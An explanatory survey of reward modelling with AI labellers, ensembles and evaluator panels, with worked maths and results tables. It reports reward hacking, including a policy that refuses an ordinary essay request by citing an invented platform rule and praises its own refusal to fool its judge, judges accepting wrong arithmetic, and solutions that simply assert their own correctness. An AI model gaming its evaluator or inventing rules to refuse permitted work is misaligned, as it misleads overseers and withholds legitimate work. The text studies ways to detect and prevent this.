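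The reward models trained on AI labels were nevertheless worse at predicting human preferences on all three tasks. For helpfulness, they were right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for those trained on human labels. This is another case where accuracy on held-out pairs does not predict how good the policy will be. The same thing happened with two different prompts for the labeller. Labels from the short prompt produced the more accurate reward model, but people preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59 per cent of the time.

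The experiment did not test robustness. For each policy, the researchers chose one of four high-scoring checkpoints using a language model's verdicts and their own reading, so the results would not show whether a policy got worse later in training. Both kinds of policy showed small signs of reward hacking. Their summaries often ended in extra full stops or spaces, which the researchers removed before the raters saw them.

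The strongest argument for AI labels was their low price. Harrison Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label. The 6 cents covers showing the model each pair of answers in both orders and generating its reasoning. At that price, a developer can afford to label a new set of answers whenever the policy changes.

### Asking for a score during training

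A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from. Retraining it on fresh labels helps but takes time. Harrison Lee and colleagues also tried a variant without a reward model, which they call direct RLAIF.

During training, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the labeller gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1 before rescaling. The labeller does not become outdated as the policy changes, because it was not trained on the initial policy's answers.

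Lee et al. tested training on direct scores with the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller. On summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the supervised one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the same labeller's preferences were first used to train a reward model. In a direct comparison, the policy trained on direct scores won 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after correcting for length. This is consistent with reward models becoming less accurate as the policy changes, but a reward model also reproduces its labeller's preferences imperfectly, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

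Direct scores may also be more accurate than pairwise labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared the two using ten language models, and the scores matched human preferences more often in every case they could test. With the largest Llama 3.1, scores matched human preferences on summaries 79.3 per cent of the time, and pairwise labels 72.8 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pairwise labels, because He and colleagues measured accuracy with the two answers in each order and averaged the results, instead of averaging the probabilities first. A model that changes its choice when the order changes therefore counts as half right, even where the averaged probabilities would have favoured the better answer.

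The labeller has to run on every answer throughout training, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. It can also still be fooled, even though it can't go stale. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems, with the verdict of a language model judge as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 steps.

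| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Every judge came to accept more solutions, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The 7-billion-parameter judge was the most robust, but it still accepted a fluent solution that was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The judges were small by current standards, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about larger ones.

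### What relabelling cannot fix

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the reward from an AI labeller as the true reward plus a systematic bias δ. If several reward models learn from that labeller, the score of model i for answer y is roughly

rᵢ(y) = true quality(y) + δ(y) + eᵢ(y),

where eᵢ is the error peculiar to that model. As with any shared error, averaging the models leaves δ alone, and so does buying more labels from the same labeller, or fresh ones for the policy's latest answers. The survey contrasts δ with the random noise in human labels, which is too kind to humans, since annotators share habits such as favouring long answers. But a group of annotators at least has different quirks that partly cancel, and a single labeller repeats its own in every label.

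In an experiment at Meta, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b both to label the training data and to judge the final policies. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores, then trained policies against these judges.

Judges that gave a score straight away failed in the usual way, with policies reaching nearly the highest possible reward while gpt-oss-120b rated those policies lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this failure, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Judges that had also learned to imitate the labeller's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b's ratings kept rising along with theirs.

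The researchers then read answers from a policy built on Llama 3.1. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It did the same in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. Adding a warning to the labeller's prompt did not stop the trick from working on gpt-oss-120b. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

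The small judges had reproduced a weakness of their labeller, and the policy exploited it. An ensemble of such judges would not have detected this, and the reference score didn't either. Policies trained with judges that learned to reason without copying the labeller's reasoning instead exploited errors of the judges themselves, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. This happened even though, at 4 billion parameters, these judges agreed with the labeller almost as often as those that copied its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement).

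### Biases in recent labellers

Position bias has shrunk in many newer models but has not disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. The gap between the first position's share of wins and one half was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a question does not reveal this bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts each time and still had a gap of 0.125.

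The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 in that study. But on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and that position was the second in 794 of them. Asking in both orders is therefore worthwhile even with a labeller that did well on another task.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between answers, below 0.011 for every model. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one feature of an answer at a time and found that language models used as evaluators favor certain styles too much, as reward models do. Their method better shows what a policy could exploit, because a correlation across ordinary answers can miss a bias that appears only when the answers are equally good.

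A language model's labels may not reflect the values it was instructed to apply. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's labels gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Language models used as labellers may also favour their own answers or those of related models. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 per cent too low to 90 per cent too high, relative to other judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on text written by the judges themselves or by a related model. This is a concern for direct RLAIF, where the labeller and the initial policy can be the same network, as they were in Harrison Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment.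 Human raters judged the resulting policy in that experiment, so self-preference can't explain its win rate, but it could still affect training.

### Adding some human labels

Using labels from several unrelated models would reduce the effect of any one model's biases. Human labels can also reveal biases that the models share, but mixing them with model labels may not help. When Harrison Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and model labels, the resulting policy did no better than one trained using human labels alone.

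Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the labeller's error instead. For a small set of pairs, they obtain both an AI label and a human one. The training loss is then

average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the small set.

The second part estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and subtracting this estimate removes the distortion. If the two sets of answers come from different sources, the method also reweights the pairs. Xia and colleagues applied the method to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

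In most of their tests, the "bias" was 40 per cent of labels flipped at random, which is again the easy kind of error. In one more realistic test, a weak model labelled dialogue answers, and a much stronger model stood in for the human annotators. The two agreed on only 62 per cent of pairs. The win rate against reference answers was 72.3 per cent with ordinary training on the mixed labels, 79.1 per cent with the corrected version, and 83.7 per cent with training entirely on the strong model's labels. The strong model also judged these comparisons, so the test measures how well the method recovers that model's preferences rather than people's.

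Which pairs people label also matters. *RLTHF* (2025) combined AI labels with human labels for a targeted 6 to 7 per cent of the pairs. Policies trained this way beat those trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, and those trained on human labels for every pair. People can also use a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working without one matched carefully checked labels 81 per cent of the time on objective questions. Language models guided by human annotators matched them 87 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent when they could also look up similar examples that people had already labelled.

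## Training models to disagree, and cheaper ensembles

Even perfectly accurate labels can fail to determine which feature of the examples a network should rely on. If two features predict the labels equally well, networks trained from different seeds tend to rely on the same one, usually the simpler, so an ordinary ensemble tends to have no member that relies on the other. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Yoonho Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed training the members to disagree.

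Their running example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In the training photos, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so recognising the background works as well as recognising the animal. A photo of a cow in the desert would show which one a classifier had learned, but the training set has none. Chest X-rays pose a similar problem. Many that show a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, and a classifier that has learned to spot drains will miss patients who have not been treated yet.

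### Different ways to fit the same labels

The method uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. In the first stage, every head learns to predict the labels of the training data. The heads also make predictions for a second set of photos, which come from the new setting and have no labels, and training pushes these predictions towards statistical independence. The full loss is

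Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where L(fᵢ) is the usual classification loss of head i on the labelled data, and the middle sum covers all pairs of heads. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photos:

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) ).

It compares how often each combination of predictions occurs with how often it would if the heads were independent. Suppose the unlabelled photos are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head classifies them by animal.

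| Second head | Both predict "cow" | Predictions differ | Both predict "camel" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also recognises the animal | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Always contradicts the first head | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Recognises the background | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

The second row shows why the method doesn't simply maximise disagreement. A head that always contradicts the first one still relies on the animal, and its mutual information with the first head is as high as an exact copy's would be. Only the head that uses the background has zero mutual information with the first.

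A head could also reach zero by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled photo. The last term in the loss discourages this by keeping each head's overall share of "cow" and "camel" predictions close to an expected share p(y), such as the share in the training data.

In the second stage, the developer picks a head. The method ranks the unlabelled photos by how far apart the heads' predictions are, a person labels the few at the top, and the developer keeps the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly. Random photos also work but require more labels, because the heads agree on many of them. A developer can sometimes choose without new labels by using a visualisation tool to see which part of a training image each head responds to.

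### Results on images and text

The hardest tests used training data in which a misleading feature predicted the label perfectly. One was a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, with every waterbird in the training data shown over water and every landbird over land. Yoonho Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that a classifier labeled least accurately. Each method used an ensemble of two members.

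| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ensemble whose members' gradients are pushed apart | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the better member chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to disagree, with the better head chosen using labels | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble hardly helped, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds independently of the background. Disagreement training produced a head that could do this. Choosing that head with 4 labelled examples from the new setting worked better than two other methods that used 128 such examples to adjust a single classifier.

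The method also did well on a less artificial shift. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, it reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on images from a hospital absent from the labelled data. The best of five alternatives that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7 per cent.

It did not always beat older methods. On the original version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature does not perfectly predict the label, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent, while the best older method reached 81.1 per cent. But that older method needed labels for the misleading feature to tune its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6 per cent.

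All of these experiments tested image and text classifiers. None of them involved training a reward model for a language model or optimising a policy, so they provide no direct evidence about reward hacking.

### Would this work for preferences?

The same kind of ambiguity can arise when training reward models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task in which the model must pick the odd one out of five foods. In one training set, four of the foods are always fruits, so "choose the one that differs from the rest" and "choose the one that isn't a fruit" give the same answers. Reward models trained only on these preferences often did no better than chance (20 per cent) on other categories. The paper's method, which also uses examples from the new categories but no labels for them, learned the intended rule. It looks for features that carry over from one set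 to the other instead of training heads to disagree.

In principle, disagreement training could be adapted to preferences. Each head would predict which of two answers people prefer. The unlabelled data would be pairs of answers from the current policy, and people would label a few of the pairs on which the heads disagreed.

However, most known biases of reward models predict the labels less well than the grass and the sand did. Yoonho Lee and colleagues point out that their heads will not diverge if only one way of predicting the labels achieves a low training loss. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time. A head that used only length could reduce its average loss to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A head that judged quality and was right 75 per cent of the time could reduce its loss to 0.56. Fitting the labels would therefore push every head towards judging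 quality and adding a small bonus for length. The disagreement term could move one head away from this mixture only by making it fit the labels worse.

Independence can also be the wrong target. If good answers in the unlabelled data are usually longer, a head that correctly measured quality and one that correctly measured length would make correlated predictions, and the loss would penalise that correlation. The method seems best suited to preference data in which a misleading feature almost always agrees with the real one.

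### Adapters that share one large network

Researchers working on language reward models mostly sought diversity through methods that needed fewer computing resources. Several groups shared one copy of the large network across the ensemble and gave each member its own small set of parameters.

A common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method from 2021. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

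W = W₀ + B · A.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns. The pair, called an adapter, contains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as W₀. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built ensembles of five adapters. They found that random starting values alone left the members too similar for their disagreement to be a useful warning, and added a term that pushes the adapters apart. For each layer, they stack the five A matrices into one tall matrix. If all five are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than a single adapter, and if they are all different it can have five times as many. Counting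 independent rows directly is hard to optimise, so they maximise

‖A‖* / ‖A‖_F,

where the nuclear norm ‖A‖* is the sum of the stack's singular values and the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F measures the overall size of its entries. Dividing by the size stops training from raising the value just by making the numbers bigger. Take two adapters with a single row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the ratio is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is √2, about 1.41.

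This term acts on the adapters' parameters, whereas Yoonho Lee and colleagues' method acts on predictions for new data. Adapters with very different parameters can still compute much the same score, for instance if the network represents length in several places and each adapter uses a different one. In the Waterbirds comparison, the ensemble trained to have different gradients did no better than an ordinary one. That gives some reason to doubt that this term helps, though gradients are not adapter weights.

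### Penalising uncertain answers

Zhai and colleagues then trained policies on the members' mean score minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of their scores. They added this to the KL penalty because the KL term can be weak for the answers that need it. If the policy samples a bad answer whose probability has halved since the start of training, the KL term for that answer is log ½, or −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates that answer, little discourages the policy from giving it.

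The effect on accuracy was modest. With Llama 2 7B, the reward model was right on 68.5 per cent of test pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, 71.0 per cent with five plain adapters and 72.0 per cent with the diversity term. With a much smaller model, the three figures were 69.4, 69.7 and 69.7.

The difference became clearer as the policy moved away from its starting point. Disagreement among plain adapters rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 and then stopped being informative, even though the harmful optimisation happened roughly between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, disagreement grew gradually over the whole range.

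Diversity alone did not prevent reward hacking. On the summarisation task, a policy trained on the mean of the diverse adapters was still clearly overoptimised, as measured by a separate 6-billion-parameter reward model. Adding the uncertainty penalty removed the decline in the reference model's score. Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty only with diverse adapters, so it is unclear how much worse plain ones would have done. They also note that calculating the nuclear norm slows training.

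### One network with several heads

Ensembling only the heads of a reward model takes even less compute than ensembling adapters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one network with three heads, each a single linear layer, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They compared it with three complete reward models combined in the same way and with a single ordinary reward model.

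The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the reference had 6.7 billion. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the instructions came from the AlpacaFarm collection and a quarter of the labels were wrong. With a single reward model, the reference score rose and then fell during a long PPO run. Averaged over three seeds, the network with three heads largely avoided this decline and reached about the same reference score as the three full models.

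The shared network also needed only one pass through the preference data, while each full model needed three. After only one pass, the full ensemble failed to prevent overoptimisation. Measured in passes, the shared network took about a ninth of the training. Ahmed and colleagues call the savings in memory and time tremendous but did not measure them in gigabytes or hours.

The wrong labels were again random, so the result shows only that averaging three heads can reduce the effect of this kind of noise about as well as averaging three networks.

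Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared heads and adapters directly. If M is the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in a linear head and A the number in an adapter, an ensemble of k members requires

separate models: k(M + L)

shared network with k heads: M + kL

shared network with k heads and k adapters: M + kL + kA.

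The ensembles had three members built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. Three separate models have about 21 billion parameters in total, while a shared network with three heads has 7 billion, plus roughly 12,000 for the three heads combined.

Adapters alone worked badly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole network with three heads on one preference dataset, then froze it and trained the adapters and heads on a second, human-labelled dataset. The other ensembles also used both datasets but without a separate final stage on human labels, which may explain part of the adapters' advantage.

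GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of an older GPT-3 model. All the ensembles won more often than a single reward model. Separate models and adapters beat plain heads in best-of-N, with N up to 200, and adapters did best in reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions scored out of ten, policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35 and those trained with plain heads 4.20. The standard errors were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also lists a score of 4.16 for separate models, but according to its text, PPO could not be run with them because of their size. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference.

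### What each design costs

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) give the most detailed figures on storage and training time in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B, then froze the network and trained ten linear heads on it. Together the heads have 20,480 parameters, so the file stayed at 9.34 gigabytes, while ten separate models would have filled about 90. Training the first model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training the heads took another 7. Ten separate models would have taken roughly 510 hours at the same rate.

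The table also lists how many times the main network has to run to score one answer. All the heads use the output of a single run. Adapters change the calculation inside the network, so it has to run once for each adapter. Adapters therefore save memory but little scoring time.

| Design | Memory | Training | Runs per answer | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate 7B models (Zhang and colleagues) | 21 billion parameters | Three full models | 3 | Higher win rate than a single model in best-of-N |
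| Three heads, 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | One full model | 1 | Higher win rate than a single model; MT-Bench 4.20 |
| Three adapters, 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion plus adapters | One full model, then three adapters | 3 | Higher win rate than a single model; MT-Bench 4.35 |
| Five diverse adapters, 7B (Zhai and colleagues) | 7 billion plus adapters | 1.25% of the parameters | 5 | Accuracy of 72.0%, against 68.5% for a single model |
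| Three heads, 1.3B (Ahmed and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | One pass, against three for each separate model | 1 | About the same reference score as three separate models |
| Ten heads, 2B (Banerjee and colleagues) | 9.34 GB, against 90 GB for separate models | 58 hours, against about 510 | 1 | No comparison with a single reward model |

The gains in the last column were measured on different tasks and with different judges, so they can't be ranked against each other. Weight averaging also needs only one forward pass per answer, but it takes several full training runs and leaves a single model, so disagreement between members can no longer be measured.

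Banerjee and colleagues tested one use of that disagreement. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO on the mean of the ten heads' scores, and 80 more with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance of those scores, which kept the policy closer to its starting point on answers the heads disagreed about. A larger reward model scored 29 per cent of the ordinary policies below the untrained one, compared with 5 per cent of those trained with the variance-based penalty. The average reward was about the same for both groups.

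Both groups used the same ensemble, so the result supports the weighting rather than the ensemble. The heads' variances averaged more than 4 on benchmark answers. If the variances were similar during training, the weighted penalty was also several times as strong overall as the ordinary one, and simply strengthening the ordinary penalty might have made the policies similarly reliable.

### Can members that share a network differ where it matters?

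A linear head can use only what the shared network passes to it. If z is the list of numbers that the network produces for an answer, head k gives that answer the score wₖ · z. Each head therefore gives the same score to two answers with the same z, however many heads there are.

When the network is frozen, another reason the heads agree is that the loss for a pair, −log σ(wₖ · (z⁺ − z⁻)), is convex in wₖ, so different seeds can't lead to separate local minima. With enough training on noisy labels, the heads converge to the same weights for every feature that differs between the two answers in any training pair. They keep their random starting weights only for features that never differ, because those features don't affect the loss.

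Suppose length varies in the training pairs and some odd kind of formatting doesn't. Three heads might each learn a weight of 1.0 for length, but weights of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1 for the formatting. An answer with ten units of extra length then gains 10 points from every head. One with ten units of the formatting gains 3, −4 and 1, so taking the minimum would reject it. Heads can therefore flag unfamiliar features with little extra compute, but they are of little use against a familiar feature that the policy exaggerates, such as length.

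Measurements of real heads are similar. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), the same researchers report how much ten reward models, apparently the ten heads described above, differed on pairs from RewardBench. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

| Type of pair | Average variance of the preferred answer's score | Average variance of the gap between the two answers |
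|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If each head made independent errors of this size on the two answers, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of a single score. The actual variance is far smaller, and on reasoning it is almost zero. Most of the apparent disagreement came from the heads having different zero points, as Eisenstein and colleagues had warned, rather than from differences over which answer was better.

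Adding more heads improves accuracy only slightly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, describes a reward model that scores the individual steps of a solution and adds a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads different from one another. On four sets of visual questions, it reports an average best-of-16 accuracy of 56.05 per cent with 10 heads, 56.50 with 20 and 56.57 with 100. The strength of the random networks needs tuning, since weak ones leave the heads too similar and strong ones outweigh what the heads have learned.

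The quality of the shared network matters more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, tested 20 small heads, 8 adapters and two other ways of estimating uncertainty, on networks of up to 32 billion parameters. Heads on a frozen general-purpose network did worse than adapters, which can change the network's features. The heads did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. No method was best in every case, and the comparison did not include training a policy.

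Adapters can differ from one another more than heads can, and developers can increase these differences. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of policies rather than reward models, found that raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 made the members more diverse, and that giving each member its own resampled data was essential. Gleave and Irving had found no significant benefit from resampling in their reward models, so it is uncertain whether the resampling result applies to reward models.

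Ensemble members that share a network can still disagree. Yoonho Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a shared network for Waterbirds, and the heads differed far more usefully than two separately trained classifiers, because the loss rewarded independent predictions on the new data and the shared network could learn both features. The members of the reward-model ensembles in the table differ by random seed or by the shape of their parameters, and none was trained to disagree about the answers a policy writes. They also lack the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues got from separate pretraining, because each ensemble uses a single pretrained network.

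## Panels of different models and the limit of averaging

The members of most ensembles so far shared a pretrained network, or at least a design. Models from different companies differ in design, training text and fine-tuning, so a panel of them should share fewer errors. Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested such a panel in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026).

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on the maths problems of GSM8K without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost as fast as in a run that used the correct answers. But when they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward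 kept rising.

By then the solutions had become formulaic. Some gave the final answer repeatedly, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered food worth $15 and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The hacked solution gives the answer 12 before any arithmetic, adds the order up to $18, and then gives the equation 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

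Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other families, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but it kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had again learned patterns of reasoning that received high scores from most of the evaluators.

Averaging log probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, averaging the logarithms gives a probability of 0.29, while the ordinary average would be 0.68. One low probability therefore lowers the score sharply, so a single evaluator that says "Yes" too readily is unlikely to explain the collapse. However, the evaluators were small and one of them was the model in training, so a panel of stronger evaluators might have lasted longer.

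### How many independent members a panel is worth

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab work out how much averaging can achieve when members share errors. Suppose a panel has J reward models. Across the possible answers to a prompt, each model's error averages zero and has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. (A model may also overrate every answer to the prompt by the same amount, but this doesn't change which answer wins.)

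The error of the panel's mean score is ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. The variance of the sum in brackets consists of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

Var(ē) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but the second grows towards ρ. J independent models would have a variance of σ²/J, so one can ask how many independent models would do as well as the actual panel. The answer is the effective number of members:

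J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is (0.2 + 0.48)σ² = 0.68σ², and the effective number of independent models is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The table shows that a larger panel helps little when the errors are strongly correlated.

| Members | Effective number, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
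| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Survey researchers have used this formula since the 1960s. Interviewing five people from one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because people in the same household give similar answers.

### What a search does with the remaining error

The variance describes a typical answer, but best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which often has an unusually large positive error. Afrin and Shihab write K for the number of answers in the search.

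If the panel's errors follow a normal distribution with variance v, the chance that any one of them exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). Among K answers, the expected number of errors above t is therefore at most K · e^(−t²/2v), which falls to one at t = √(2v log K). Errors much larger than this are unlikely to turn up. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the panel overstates the chosen answer's quality by no more than

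√(2v log K),

apart from any constant shift for the prompt. The result also holds for other distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

For a single model with σ = 1, the bound is 2.1 for 10 answers, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. It rises more and more slowly as the number of answers grows, but it never stops rising. Using a panel of five models with a correlation of 0.6 multiplies these figures by √0.68, or about 0.82, which lowers the bound by only 18 per cent. Five independent models would lower it by 55 per cent. With the correlation still at 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would lower it by only 23 per cent.

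A longer search can cancel the panel's advantage. The panel of five has the same bound at about 870 answers as the single model has at 100.

The bound on the quality lost relative to the best of the K answers is twice as large. A worse answer can win only if its error exceeds the better answer's by at least their difference in quality. In the extreme case, the panel greatly overrates the worse answer and greatly underrates the better one.

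These are upper limits, and actual losses can be far smaller. In simulations with normally distributed quality and errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound, and the lost quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its own. The bounds hold only if the errors keep averaging zero as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards a kind of answer that every member overrates. This is probably what caused the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, and a bound for best-of-N is little guide to how bad such a collapse can get.

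### Why disagreement misses shared errors

To see what the members' disagreement measures, split each error into two parts, e_j = c + u_j. All members share c, while u_j belongs to member j alone, and the parts are independent of one another. Then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. In the example with five models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, so Var(c) is 0.6 and Var(u) is 0.4. The mean's error then has a variance of 0.68 and the disagreement averages 0.32. Together they make up the whole error variance of a single model. Disagreement is therefore exactly the part of the error that averaging cancels.

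The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula, so if it grew, the panel would become less reliable but its members would agree as closely as before. Conversely, members with large but independent errors can disagree a lot and still have an accurate mean. This helps explain why Gleave and Irving found that disagreement was a weak guide to error.

No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every panel member shares. Suppose every member gives an answer one extra point for being written as a list. The panel is right if lists really are one point better, but every member overrates them by one point if they are no better. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them.

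Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Adding any function h of the answer that averages to zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, changes the shared error but leaves all the scores the same. The limit matters in practice because a bias towards lists was among those that persisted in 2023 even when members were pretrained separately.

Some methods estimate shared errors without labels by assuming the errors have a particular structure. CARE, for example, models the scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden biases. Its estimates are only as accurate as that assumption, and the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

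### Using two outside checks

Finding the shared error therefore takes information from outside the panel, such as known answers or a separate judge. Suppose this outside check is imperfect and measures the true quality plus an error η with variance τ². Subtracting the check from each member's score gives e_j − η. The same −η appears in every member's measured error, so it looks like a shared error and raises the estimated variance of the shared error by τ².

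A second check can remove this distortion. If the two checks have errors η₁ and η₂, which are independent of each other and of the panel's errors, then

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē).

The covariance is the average product of the two measured errors. Every product that involves η₁ or η₂ averages to zero, so the covariance equals the panel's own variance. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, a single check with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, and two such checks gave 0.62.

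The estimate can be far too low if the checks are not independent. Suppose one check has the same bias as the panel, so that η₁ = c. Subtracting it removes the shared error from one factor of the product, and the estimate falls to Var(u)/J, even if the other check is sound. In the example with five models, the estimate would be 0.08 instead of 0.68, making the panel look much better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend checks that work in different ways, such as a program that compares solutions with known answers and a judge from outside the panel.

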